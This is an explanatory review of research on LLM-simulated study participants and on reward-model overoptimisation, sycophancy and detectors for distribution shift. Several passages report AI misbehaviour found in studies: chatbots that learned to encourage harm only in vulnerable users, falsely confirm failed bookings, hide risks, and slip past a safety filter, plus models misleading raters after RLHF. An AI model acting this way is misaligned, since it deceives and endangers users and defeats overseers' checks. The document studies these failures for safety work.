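Another experiment in the same paper suggests that more advanced models do not always simulate people better. Aher and colleagues asked simulated people for the melting point of aluminium. The median human guess in an earlier study was 240°C, but most participants simulated by the more advanced models gave exactly 660°C, the correct answer.

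Newer models have also been less consistent in the Milgram experiment. In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) adapted the same procedure for three later models. DeepSeek V3 behaved much like Milgram's participants, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 started quitting earlier. The researchers excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it kept replying that it could not pretend. A model may refuse because its developers trained it to avoid violent content, and such a refusal is not a prediction that a person would refuse.

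Zakazov and colleagues then gave the simulated teacher a personality. In a human study they used for comparison, more agreeable people gave stronger shocks, perhaps because they found it harder to defy the experimenter. The models showed the opposite pattern. With GPT-4o, all of the most agreeable teachers quit before 315 volts, while the least agreeable seldom quit at all. In the simulations, "agreeable" seemed to mean "good". The human study included only 66people, who had taken part in a French game-show version of the experiment, so its result may not be exact. But a simulator that gets the overall rate about right and reverses the effect of personality would be a poor guide to who is at risk from a manipulative message.

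*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a repeated game in which people connected in a network chose whether to cooperate. It reports that simulated groups could reproduce the overall course of cooperation, but individual people varied in ways that the simulated players did not. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, tested ten models on 12 classic studies with four ways of setting up the simulated participants. Agreement with the human results was limited and inconsistent, and neither using larger models nor combining several reliably improved it.

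Some reruns of Milgram test whether the models themselves would obey. One is Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*. Their post about the work, *Open source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks*, reports that most of 11 open models reached or came close to the final shock before refusing. This is useful to a company that plans to let a model act on instructions, but it is not evidence that the models predict people well, because a model could obey every order itself and still correctly predict that a third of people would refuse.

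### Why agreement is weak evidence

Milgram's result is almost certainly in the models' training data, because it appears in textbooks, documentaries and many web pages. A model that gets close to Milgram's 65% obedience rate may have learned it from those sources.

Zakazov and colleagues argue that they can set this concern aside because they wrote the scene in the third person, about "The Teacher", so the model had to continue a story rather than give an opinion about the experiment. That is not very reassuring, because the training data contain third-person accounts of a teacher, a learner and an experimenter.

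*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gives more direct evidence of the problem. In a large set of trials based on classic psychology experiments, language models showed some of the human effects only when the prompt named the experiment. People show these effects without being told their names, so in those cases the models were probably drawing on what they had read about the result.

Aher and colleagues tried to deal with leakage by inventing a new scenario. The participant believes the study is about keeping sleepy drivers awake. Whenever the driver drives dangerously, the participant has to press a button that briefly submerges her in water. After 20 submersions she pulls over and honks her horn, and after two more she goes silent. Again, 75 of the 100 simulated participants obeyed to the end.

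The new wording makes simple recall less likely. But the scenario keeps Milgram's 30 steps, the protest at step 20 and the insistent experimenter, so a model could follow the familiar plot even without the original wording. Aher and colleagues acknowledge that some similarity is unavoidable. More importantly, the submersion version has no human result to compare with the 75%, and no researcher could ethically collect one. Human data exist only for the shock version, where leakage is a greater problem.

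Researchers can avoid this dilemma when the experiment is harmless. One team compared a model's predictions with the results of survey experiments, some of them unpublished and therefore absent from its training data. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports that the correlation with human results was 0.85 for published studies and 0.90 for unpublished ones. This is good evidence that language models can do more than repeat known findings. However, correlation ignores scale, so a model that doubled every effect would still score 1, and Hullman and colleagues note that the predicted effects were larger than the human ones. The result also does not cover experiments that are too harmful to run, since people could take part in all of these studies.

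Using Milgram's experiments to adjust a simulator creates a different problem. *CoBRA* (2025) uses the obedience scenario to measure and set how strongly simulated people defer to authority. This may help researchers build agents with a chosen level of deference. But once researchers have tuned an agent to behave like Milgram's participants, they can no longer test it by comparing it with Milgram's results.

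### What validation would have to show

Hullman and colleagues set out two conditions under which researchers could simply replace people with a model. The first is *no training leakage*, which means the model must not have trained on any scenario in the population the researchers want to draw conclusions about. Suppose a model gets 5% of answers wrong for famous experiments and 40% wrong for new ones. A test of only famous experiments would show a 5% error rate, however many it included.

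Researchers can meet this condition by using a model with public training data or choosing studies newer than the model's training data. The first option often rules out the large commercial models that have imitated people best, because their developers seldom release the training data. Few researchers have tried the second, according to the review of 53 studies mentioned earlier.

The second condition is that the model's errors, even if small on average, must not distort the quantity under study. For example, two groups of equal size might both give an average rating of 50, while a model predicts 55 for one and 45 for the other. The overall average would be exactly right, but the predictions would show a ten-point difference between the groups that does not exist. In one simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, labels that were 90% accurate led to intervals that contained the true value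 only about 40% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

This second condition is especially doubtful for sensitive material, because the replication rate fell from 77% to 42% on topics such as race and gender.

### Correcting the model with human answers

The alternative that Hullman and colleagues recommend for confirming a hypothesis is *statistical calibration*. It does not require the model to be accurate. Researchers collect human answers for some of the cases, measure how far the model is off, and subtract that error from its overall average:

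corrected mean = model's mean on all cases − (model's mean on shared cases − people's mean on shared cases)

Shared cases have both a model prediction and a human answer. Suppose a developer wants the average rating, from 0 to 100, that people would give to 10,000 messages. The model's mean prediction for all of them is 60. On 200 of these messages, drawn at random, the model's mean prediction is 58 and the mean human rating is 50. The model is therefore about 8 points too high, and the corrected mean is 60 − 8 = 52.

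A related method, *prediction-powered inference*, starts from the human mean and adds a setting, λ, for how much to rely on the model:

corrected mean = people's mean on shared cases − λ × (model's mean on shared cases − model's mean on all cases)

With the same figures, this is 50 − λ × (58 − 60), or 50 + 2λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the model and gives 50. Setting it to 1 gives 52, the same as before. The extra 2 points are added because the model's average is lower on the 200 messages than on the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly worse messages. Researchers choose the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor model gets little weight.

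Calibration works even if the model has memorised some famous scenarios, because comparing its answers with human answers shows its actual error on the cases that both have judged. These shared cases must represent the full set, or have known weights that correct for the difference, and the model must not have trained on the human answers used for the correction.

Combining model predictions with human answers has so far saved researchers only a modest amount of work. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions gave the same precision as at most 11,275 human decisions alone, a gain of about 13%. Hullman and colleagues point out that a team with enough human answers to estimate the model's error reliably may already have enough to answer its question without the model.

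### A condition that no person may enter

For a withheld condition, the obstacle is more basic. Write the correction as an average over the n people who have been through the condition:

correction = (1/n) × sum of (human answer − model's prediction)

If researchers may not put anyone in an experimental condition, they have no human responses to average, and running the model more times cannot supply them.

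A researcher could use the model's error in the shock experiment to correct its result for the submersion experiment. In the shock experiment, 75% of simulated participants and 65% of human participants obeyed to the end, so the correction is −10 points. Applying it to the submersion experiment would lower the simulated rate from 75% to 65%. This assumes that the model overestimates obedience by the same amount in both experiments. People might find drowning more frightening than electric shocks and refuse much sooner, and a model that repeats the course of Milgram's experiment would miss the difference.

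Combining calibration with Burger's method could give a correction that is badly wrong for later steps. Researchers would run the submersion experiment with people up to step 10, stop, and correct the model with what they had seen. In the shock data, all 40 of Milgram's participants and at least 98 of the 100 simulated ones were still obeying at step 10, so the correction would have been between 0 and +2 points. By step 30, the correction needed was −10 points.

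Simulated participants can still be useful when their answers do not have to be right. In *UnexpectedParrots*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) use them to find questions that people might interpret differently. Their system gives a draft study to 50 simulated people and looks for conflicting interpretations in the reasoning that the model writes before each answer. A question that can be read in incompatible ways needs rewriting, whether a person or a model found those readings. If a study exposes volunteers to upsetting material, finding such a flaw beforehand could prevent a second round of exposure.

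## Reward models optimised beyond their training data

The teams that reran Milgram's experiment with language models picked a scenario and recorded the model's prediction, without searching for scenarios in which it would be wrong. Developers unintentionally do something close to such a search when they train a chatbot against a reward model. Training favours the replies with the highest scores, and a reply can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Overrated replies tend to be unlike any that raters compared, because no human choices corrected their scores. The chatbot produces more of these replies as developers optimise harder.

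### How a rare, bad reply wins

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which a language model has three possible replies to a prompt.

| Reply | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Misleading feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

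True acceptability is the probability that the reply is acceptable. The misleading feature is a trait, such as a confident tone, that the reward model has learned to reward even though it does not make a reply acceptable. The reward is 0.6 times the true acceptability plus 0.4 times the misleading feature. Reply C, the worst reply, therefore gets 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.64, slightly more than the best reply.

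This reward model would do well in an ordinary test. If raters compared random pairs of different replies and always chose the more acceptable one, its ranking would match their choices 92% of the time, because it correctly ranks A above B and only about 8% of the pairs include C.

Suppose the developer uses *best-of-n*, generating n replies and keeping the one with the highest reward. With a single reply, the average acceptability is 0.74. With four, it rises to 0.84, because A is usually chosen over B and C seldom appears. With 100, C appears at least once in 87% of batches and is chosen whenever it does, so the average falls to 0.47. As n grows, the average approaches 0.4. Gans reaches the same limit with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

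Raters could correct this error. Among 10,000 random pairs of replies, about 400 would include C, and those comparisons would show that people like it least. If researchers withheld C from raters, none of the comparisons would include it, which is the lack of overlap described earlier. The chatbot could still produce C, and the reward model could still score it.

### Measuring the decline with a gold model

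To measure how true quality changes during optimisation, researchers need a great many human ratings of the new replies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that expense with a *gold model*, a fixed reward model that stands in for the raters. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They generated pairs of replies to the same prompts. The gold model, which had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), scored both replies, and the higher-scoring one counted as preferred.
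2. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. These were the proxy models.
3. They optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning.
4. They scored the resulting replies with the gold model.

They also needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the language model. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probability of each reply y before optimisation, π₀(y), with its probability afterwards, π(y):

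KL = sum over replies of π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the model gives more probability to replies that used to be rare. Gao and colleagues took its square root as their distance, d. For best-of-n nobody has to measure the divergence, because it follows from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two curves fitted the gold score well:

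best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The score starts at zero for the original model. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method; α determines the improvement and β the decline. The table shows the best-of-n curve for α = 1 and β = 0.25, round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Replies generated (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
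| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = 2 and falls back to zero at d = 4, where the replies are no better than the original model's. Few developers would generate the 24 million replies to one prompt that best-of-n needs to reach d = 4. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further than best-of-n can, but the gold score also peaks at a larger d.

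Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. This makes the curve more convincing than one fitted to all the data afterwards. The decline was smaller when the proxy was larger or trained on more comparisons, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Developers often reduce the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In these experiments, this penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier on the same curve, though the result may depend on the training settings.

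Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from replies outside the proxy's training data, where its scores no longer track the gold model's. Random noise in the proxy's scores does not easily explain the fall. If the true scores and the noise both followed a bell curve, selecting replies with high proxy scores would still raise the true score, though by less than the proxy indicated.

A developer cannot decide when to stop from the distance alone. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy which adds the same constant to every true score ranks all replies correctly, however far the model moves. But a proxy with a serious error close to the starting point can do harm after a small move. The safe distance may therefore differ between reward models, and finding it requires true scores for the optimised replies.

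Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the gold score under reinforcement learning, if α and β stay the same in each round. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 10, using four rounds instead of one would raise the predicted score from 4.2 to 7.7. But this method requires showing raters the new replies, so it cannot help with replies that they are not shown. Other researchers have tried combining several reward models or lowering the score where a model is uncertain.

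### What a gold model cannot show

A gold model is also a reward model and makes errors. Gao and colleagues built both the gold model and the proxies from the GPT-3 family of language models, and warn that similarities between reward models could make their results differ from what happens with people. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate a reply, the experiment records no error.

A gold model also has no psychology to manipulate, such as a fear of losing savings or a wish to be told it is right. A person might rate the savings message differently after learning about the trick, but a gold model gives it one score, which counts as the true score in the experiment. The experiment can therefore show a proxy diverging from its target, but it can't show a chatbot leading its raters away from what they would think on reflection.

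Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The raters approved, and a simulator that predicted their approval perfectly would have made the same mistake. The language models in the experiment were also too weak to exploit a proxy deliberately, and they caution that the curves may not hold for models that can.

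### Showing people the over-optimised replies

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had people judge over-optimised outputs. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model based on human comparisons. They then optimised against an early version of that reward model to different degrees and asked raters to compare the resulting summaries with the posters' own.

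A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the raters liked them less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. This is good evidence that the rise and fall also occurs when people, rather than gold models, judge the results.

Stiennon and colleagues could run this check because reading a bad summary of a post about a first date harms nobody. It is also unlikely to change what a rater wants from a summary, so the rater's response after reading it is a reasonable guide to their considered judgment. Neither point would hold if optimisation had produced encouragement to self-harm.

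Even with harmless text, it can be hard to tell how much of a drop in agreement with raters is due to the reward model. The larger of the two main reward models matched raters' choices in about 70% of comparisons between summaries from a model without reward training, and in 62% for summaries from the optimised model. Agreement between raters also fell, from about 71% to 60%, so the optimised summaries may simply have been harder to tell apart.

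Stiennon and colleagues also ran tests that needed no raters, because they knew in advance which summary was worse. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, the smaller model usually scored a summary higher with "What should I do?" added at the end, even though the posters were not asking for advice.

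Researchers could run similar tests on withheld messages without asking anyone to rate them. For example, they could add a false claim to a manipulative message and check that its score falls. If the score did not fall, the test would have found a definite error, but a pass would show only that the model had penalised the flaw the researchers thought to add.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024), another human study, used questions with known answers to separate what raters approved from what was right. People judged a language model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training against a reward model of this kind. After the training, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for questions about a text and by 18% for programming problems. The study took 150 hours of human work.

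The researchers could detect the problem because they had correct answers to compare with. There is no correct answer to compare with for a message that urges someone to cut off their family, and its effect on the rater could be much worse than a wrong mark in a programming test.

### Newer curves and their limits

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. They found that the reinforcement-learning curve from 2022 fitted their results too. Their gold score also came from a model, as it measured how often GPT-4 preferred the new outputs to human-written ones.

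Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the achievable improvement depends on the amount of preference data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, they find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

The reasoning behind log M is directly relevant to withheld inputs. In the mathematical model, the quality of each reply is an independent draw from a bell curve. If a reply appears in no comparison, the data provide no evidence that it is better than average, so choosing it brings no expected gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves only slowly with more draws. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

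Independence is a strong assumption, because real reward models generalise to some extent from one reply to similar ones. The formula still fitted well when Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, though for the smallest proxy a curve based on log M fitted about as well. They leave testing the formula with human preferences to future work.

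Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, do use human ratings. Their method predicts how much people will like the optimised outputs before anyone optimises. Several people rate the same items, such as summaries or translations, and the researchers compare those ratings with the proxy's scores. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, as before, the prediction is:

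human gain = A·d + B·d²

A measures how closely the proxy's scores follow the human ratings. B is a correction that depends on how people rate the items with extreme proxy scores. The formula has the same form as the best-of-n curve from 2022, with A in place of α and −B in place of β. On held-out items, the formula predicted the gain better than A alone.

Choi and colleagues checked the method only up to a KL divergence of 0.10 and make no forecast beyond it. Choosing the better of two replies normally produces a divergence of about 0.19, which already exceeds that range. A developer can therefore use the method to judge whether gentle optimisation is likely to help, but not to locate the peak. In a small test with actual training, the gain was about half what the idealised calculation gave. For withheld inputs, a developer would have no ratings from which to estimate A or B.

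*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise and fall in a type of training now common for open-ended tasks. A language-model judge checks each reply against a written list of criteria, called a rubric, and the share of criteria met becomes the reward. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on a separate set of medical questions. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies, and so did a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which served as the gold judge.

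The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The drop was much larger in a second experiment on science questions, from 67.5% to about 46%. The reward on the medical rubrics used in training was about 98% late in the run, so a developer looking only at that figure would have had no warning of the decline.

If the gold judge were always too strict by the same amount, its score would still rise along with the training judge's, so constant strictness can't explain this pattern. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that errors that changed during training could explain it. They looked at which criteria the training judge wrongly marked as met and concluded that the model had learned to write template-like answers. To counter this, they leave out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no criterion always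 earns a reward. Leaving out about half of the rubric reduced the drop on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4.

### Manipulation learned from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to get positive feedback, such as a thumbs-up, from users simulated by a language model. Unlike the raters in the experiments above, these were users a chatbot could flatter or mislead about their own lives. The researchers did not use real people because repeatedly deploying the chatbots would have been very costly and might have been unethical.

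The chatbots started out with ordinary safety training and behaved acceptably in most of the test situations. Within a few rounds of training, they learned harmful ways of pleasing the simulated users:

- In conversations resembling therapy, the chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or act violently.
- When a booking tool failed, the chatbot told users that their booking had gone through.
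- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, the chatbot left out the risks.
- When users expressed political views, the chatbot agreed strongly, however extreme the views were.

In a further experiment on the therapy conversations, some users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest gave better feedback for sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them.

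This behaviour is easy to miss. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a tester who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none of them. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model. Adding safety examples to the training improved some chatbots' scores on these tests but did not make the therapy conversations much less harmful.

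The team also tried having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. With this filter, the chatbot in the booking task stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of making one, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter was another model of human judgment, and the chatbot learned to give replies that got past it.

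Some parts of this result are better evidence about real users than others. Williams and colleagues instructed some simulated users to reward harmful encouragement, so the good feedback it earned was built in, but the chatbot learned for itself how to find those users. The team argues that its results matter as long as a small minority of real users would give feedback like this, which seems plausible. But the experiment cannot show how large that minority is or whether the same wording would influence them. Testing that directly would mean showing vulnerable people encouragement to use drugs.

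### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that had some of the same faults. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

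Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so they may have been only part of the cause. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

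Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to some users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Most of the automated tests also looked good, but none of those used in release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

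The A/B test used real people instead of simulated ones, and it may have accurately measured how they responded to the output they saw. Users liked being agreed with, but their approval did not show whether the advice was good for them. The expert testers came closer to a considered judgment, probably because they were assessing the model's behaviour rather than asking it for help with their own problems.

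OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should be a better target when people eventually find out that they were badly advised. Some people never find out, though, so their satisfaction would not reflect the bad advice.

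## Ensembles and shift detectors as warnings for reward models

OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was off about the GPT-4o update by talking to it. For inputs that people may not see, developers would need a warning that they can compute from the input and the reward model alone. Such a warning could indicate that the input is unlike the training data, that the reward model is uncertain about it, or that the reward model is wrong about it. Developers want to know when the reward model is wrong, but the available methods measure only how unusual the input is or how uncertain the model is.

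### Unfamiliar, uncertain or wrong

A reward model trained on English text may correctly score a French translation of a good recipe, even though the translation is unlike anything in its training set. The model should be uncertain when it compares two equally good summaries, even though both are ordinary inputs. If the savings message from earlier were written in the same friendly tone as sound financial advice, a reward model might treat it as familiar, prefer it with 95% confidence, and be wrong about what people would think of it on reflection.

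Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show how easily a model can miss an unfamiliar input. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, so its internal representations of the two were very similar. A standard detector rated a dog as stranger than a familiar picture only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

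The opposite error also occurs. Classifiers were uncertain about photographs that contained several objects, even though these photographs came from the same collection as the training data.

### How the detectors compute a score

One family of detectors measures distance. Before a neural network gives its output, it turns the input x into a list of numbers h(x), its internal representation. The developer records the average representation μ of each class c in the training data, and a matrix Σ that describes how the numbers usually vary around those averages. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is:

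D²(x) = minimum over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in directions where the data vary little. If one number has a standard deviation of 1 and another, uncorrelated with it, has a standard deviation of 10, a value 5 units from the average adds 25 to D² for the first and 0.25 for the second. A reward model has no classes, but a developer can treat all the rated replies as a single class.

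A second family uses the model's outputs. For a reward model comparing two replies, confidence is the larger of the two preference probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, instead adapted the energy score, which classifiers already used:

energy = −log(e^r(A) + e^r(B))

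Higher energy is supposed to indicate a less familiar pair. Replies that score 2 and 1 have an energy of about −2.3, while replies that score −2 and −3 have an energy of about 1.7, although the confidence is 73% in both cases.

This creates two problems for reward models. First, adding ten points to both scores changes no preference but lowers the energy by ten, so the energy depends partly on an arbitrary constant. Second, optimisation tends to find replies that the model badly overrates, and their high rewards give them low energy, which makes them look familiar.

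A two-sample test compares batches instead of single inputs. A developer could take 1,000 replies that raters compared and 1,000 recent ones, and measure how much the two batches differ. They would repeatedly shuffle all 2,000 and split them in half to see how often chance gives a difference that large. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found in *Failing Loudly* that such tests worked best when a pre-trained classifier first reduced each input to a few numbers. But a chatbot's training is meant to change its replies, so a test with enough data would nearly always find a difference, whether the change was good or bad.

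The last method trains several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and measures how much their scores for the same reply differ, usually with the standard deviation.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of inputs are shifted, and a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 shifted ones and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. Only 95 of the 590 flagged inputs, or 16%, are shifted.

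If optimisation raised the share of shifted inputs to 60%, the same detector's alarms would be correct 97% of the time. A developer therefore needs some idea of how common shifted inputs are to interpret an alarm.

Real detectors are often much weaker than this one. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with several scores based on the models' outputs, setting each threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images passed too. In a language test with a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, detectors at the same threshold missed over 90% of the examples from two other datasets. One of those datasets poses the same task with different sentences, so the model may have judged many of the missed examples correctly.

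### How accurate reward models are under shift

LeVine and colleagues tested a reward model trained on English summaries by translating the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The model picked the summary that people preferred 72.3% of the time in English, 70.3% when only the source texts were translated, 65.7% when only the summaries were, and 64.4% when both were.

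The energy score detected these shifts only weakly. It rated a translated example as less familiar than an English one between 63% and 77% of the time, depending on what the researchers translated. Even when they translated both parts, the detector missed about 60% of the translated examples at a threshold that accepted 95% of the English ones.

These accuracies also show that an alarm can be fairly good evidence of a shift but almost no evidence of an error. Suppose the reward model is wrong on 27.7% of ordinary comparisons and 35.6% of shifted ones, and alarms are otherwise unrelated to errors. With the stronger detector from the example above, the model is then wrong on 29% of the comparisons that set off an alarm, compared with 28% of all comparisons.

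LeVine and colleagues also replaced, inserted or deleted random words in the summaries. When they changed only a few words, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. When they changed many, confidence also fell and matched accuracy better, though they acknowledge that the original human preferences may no longer apply to such text. A fluent manipulative message is probably more like the lightly altered summaries than the heavily altered ones.

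*Generalization Analogies* (2023) reports a more encouraging result. Across 69 distribution shifts, reward models did remarkably well on the extreme ones, partly because they gave higher scores to text that a language model assigns high probability. But they often failed when the prompt offered "$100" for a wrong answer. Favoring predictable text gives the right result when the better reply is also the more natural one, but it does not guard against a well-written scam, which also reads naturally.

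Newer work shows that two reward models can react very differently to the same shift. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two designs built from the same language models and trained on the same data. An *explicit* reward model computes its score from the internal representation of the whole reply. An *implicit* one uses the probability π(y|x) that a language model gives to reply y after prompt x, compared with the probability π₀(y|x) before training:

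r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

The constant β only sets the scale. The table gives average accuracies over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
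| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

A developer choosing by held-out accuracy on chat would pick the explicit model, which is ten points worse on maths and code. For the models trained on maths, held-out accuracy gives no reason to prefer either design, but on a second maths benchmark one is almost perfect and the other is close to guessing.

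In a smaller experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer replies that agreed with a statement, using four wordings for agreement and four for disagreement. Both types learned these perfectly. On new wordings with the same meaning, the explicit models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%, far below chance. The researchers attribute this drop to the implicit models' reliance on particular words, since raising the score of one wording can lower the score of another with the same meaning.

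The researchers could measure these failures because every test comparison had a label showing which reply was better. A developer would not have these labels for withheld inputs, and so would not know which row of such a table applied.

### What an ensemble can correct

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five reward models against a gold model. The five had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds, which set some of their starting values and the order of the data. The team combined the scores in three ways:

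- mean: the average score
- worst case: the lowest score
- uncertainty-weighted: the average minus λ times the variance

Suppose all five models give an ordinary reply a score of 2, but they give a strange reply scores of 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0. The strange reply has the higher mean, 2.6 to 2. Its lowest score is 0, and its variance is 3.44, so with λ = 0.5 its uncertainty-weighted score is 0.88. The ordinary reply scores 2 on both of these measures, so choosing by either one favors it.

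With best-of-n, all three rules improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model. When the team flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between raters, the improvement rose to about 75%. The gold score did not decline under the two cautious rules with up to 12,500 replies per prompt, but it did decline under the mean when labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, preventing a decline under the cautious rules also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

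Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then made five reward models from each. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest reward models were 71.4% accurate on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining were each used to pick the best of 16 replies, their choices differed more than half the time.

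Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles that shared it. In a test of best-of-n on summaries, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than the original model's in 90% of cases when the ensemble's pretraining differed, 87.3% when it was shared, and 85.3% when a single reward model made the choice. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

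Neither kind of ensemble prevented every unwanted pattern in the trained models' outputs. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists, but after reinforcement learning, roughly half of the chatbot's replies were. Models trained to write high-quality summaries produced summaries twice as long as before, while those trained for factual accuracy produced shorter ones that left out numbers.

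### Why the members make the same mistakes

Write each reward model's error on a reply as a shared part b plus an individual part:

error of model k = b + e_k

Averaging reduces the individual errors e_k but leaves the shared error b unchanged. If the e_k are independent with a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.45 for five members and 0.1 for 100. The shared error also cancels when one member's score is subtracted from another's, so the members disagree equally whether b is 0 or 3. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for training. As an ensemble grows, optimisation approaches the best outcome if the members' errors average to zero, and otherwise approaches the outcome that their shared bias favours.

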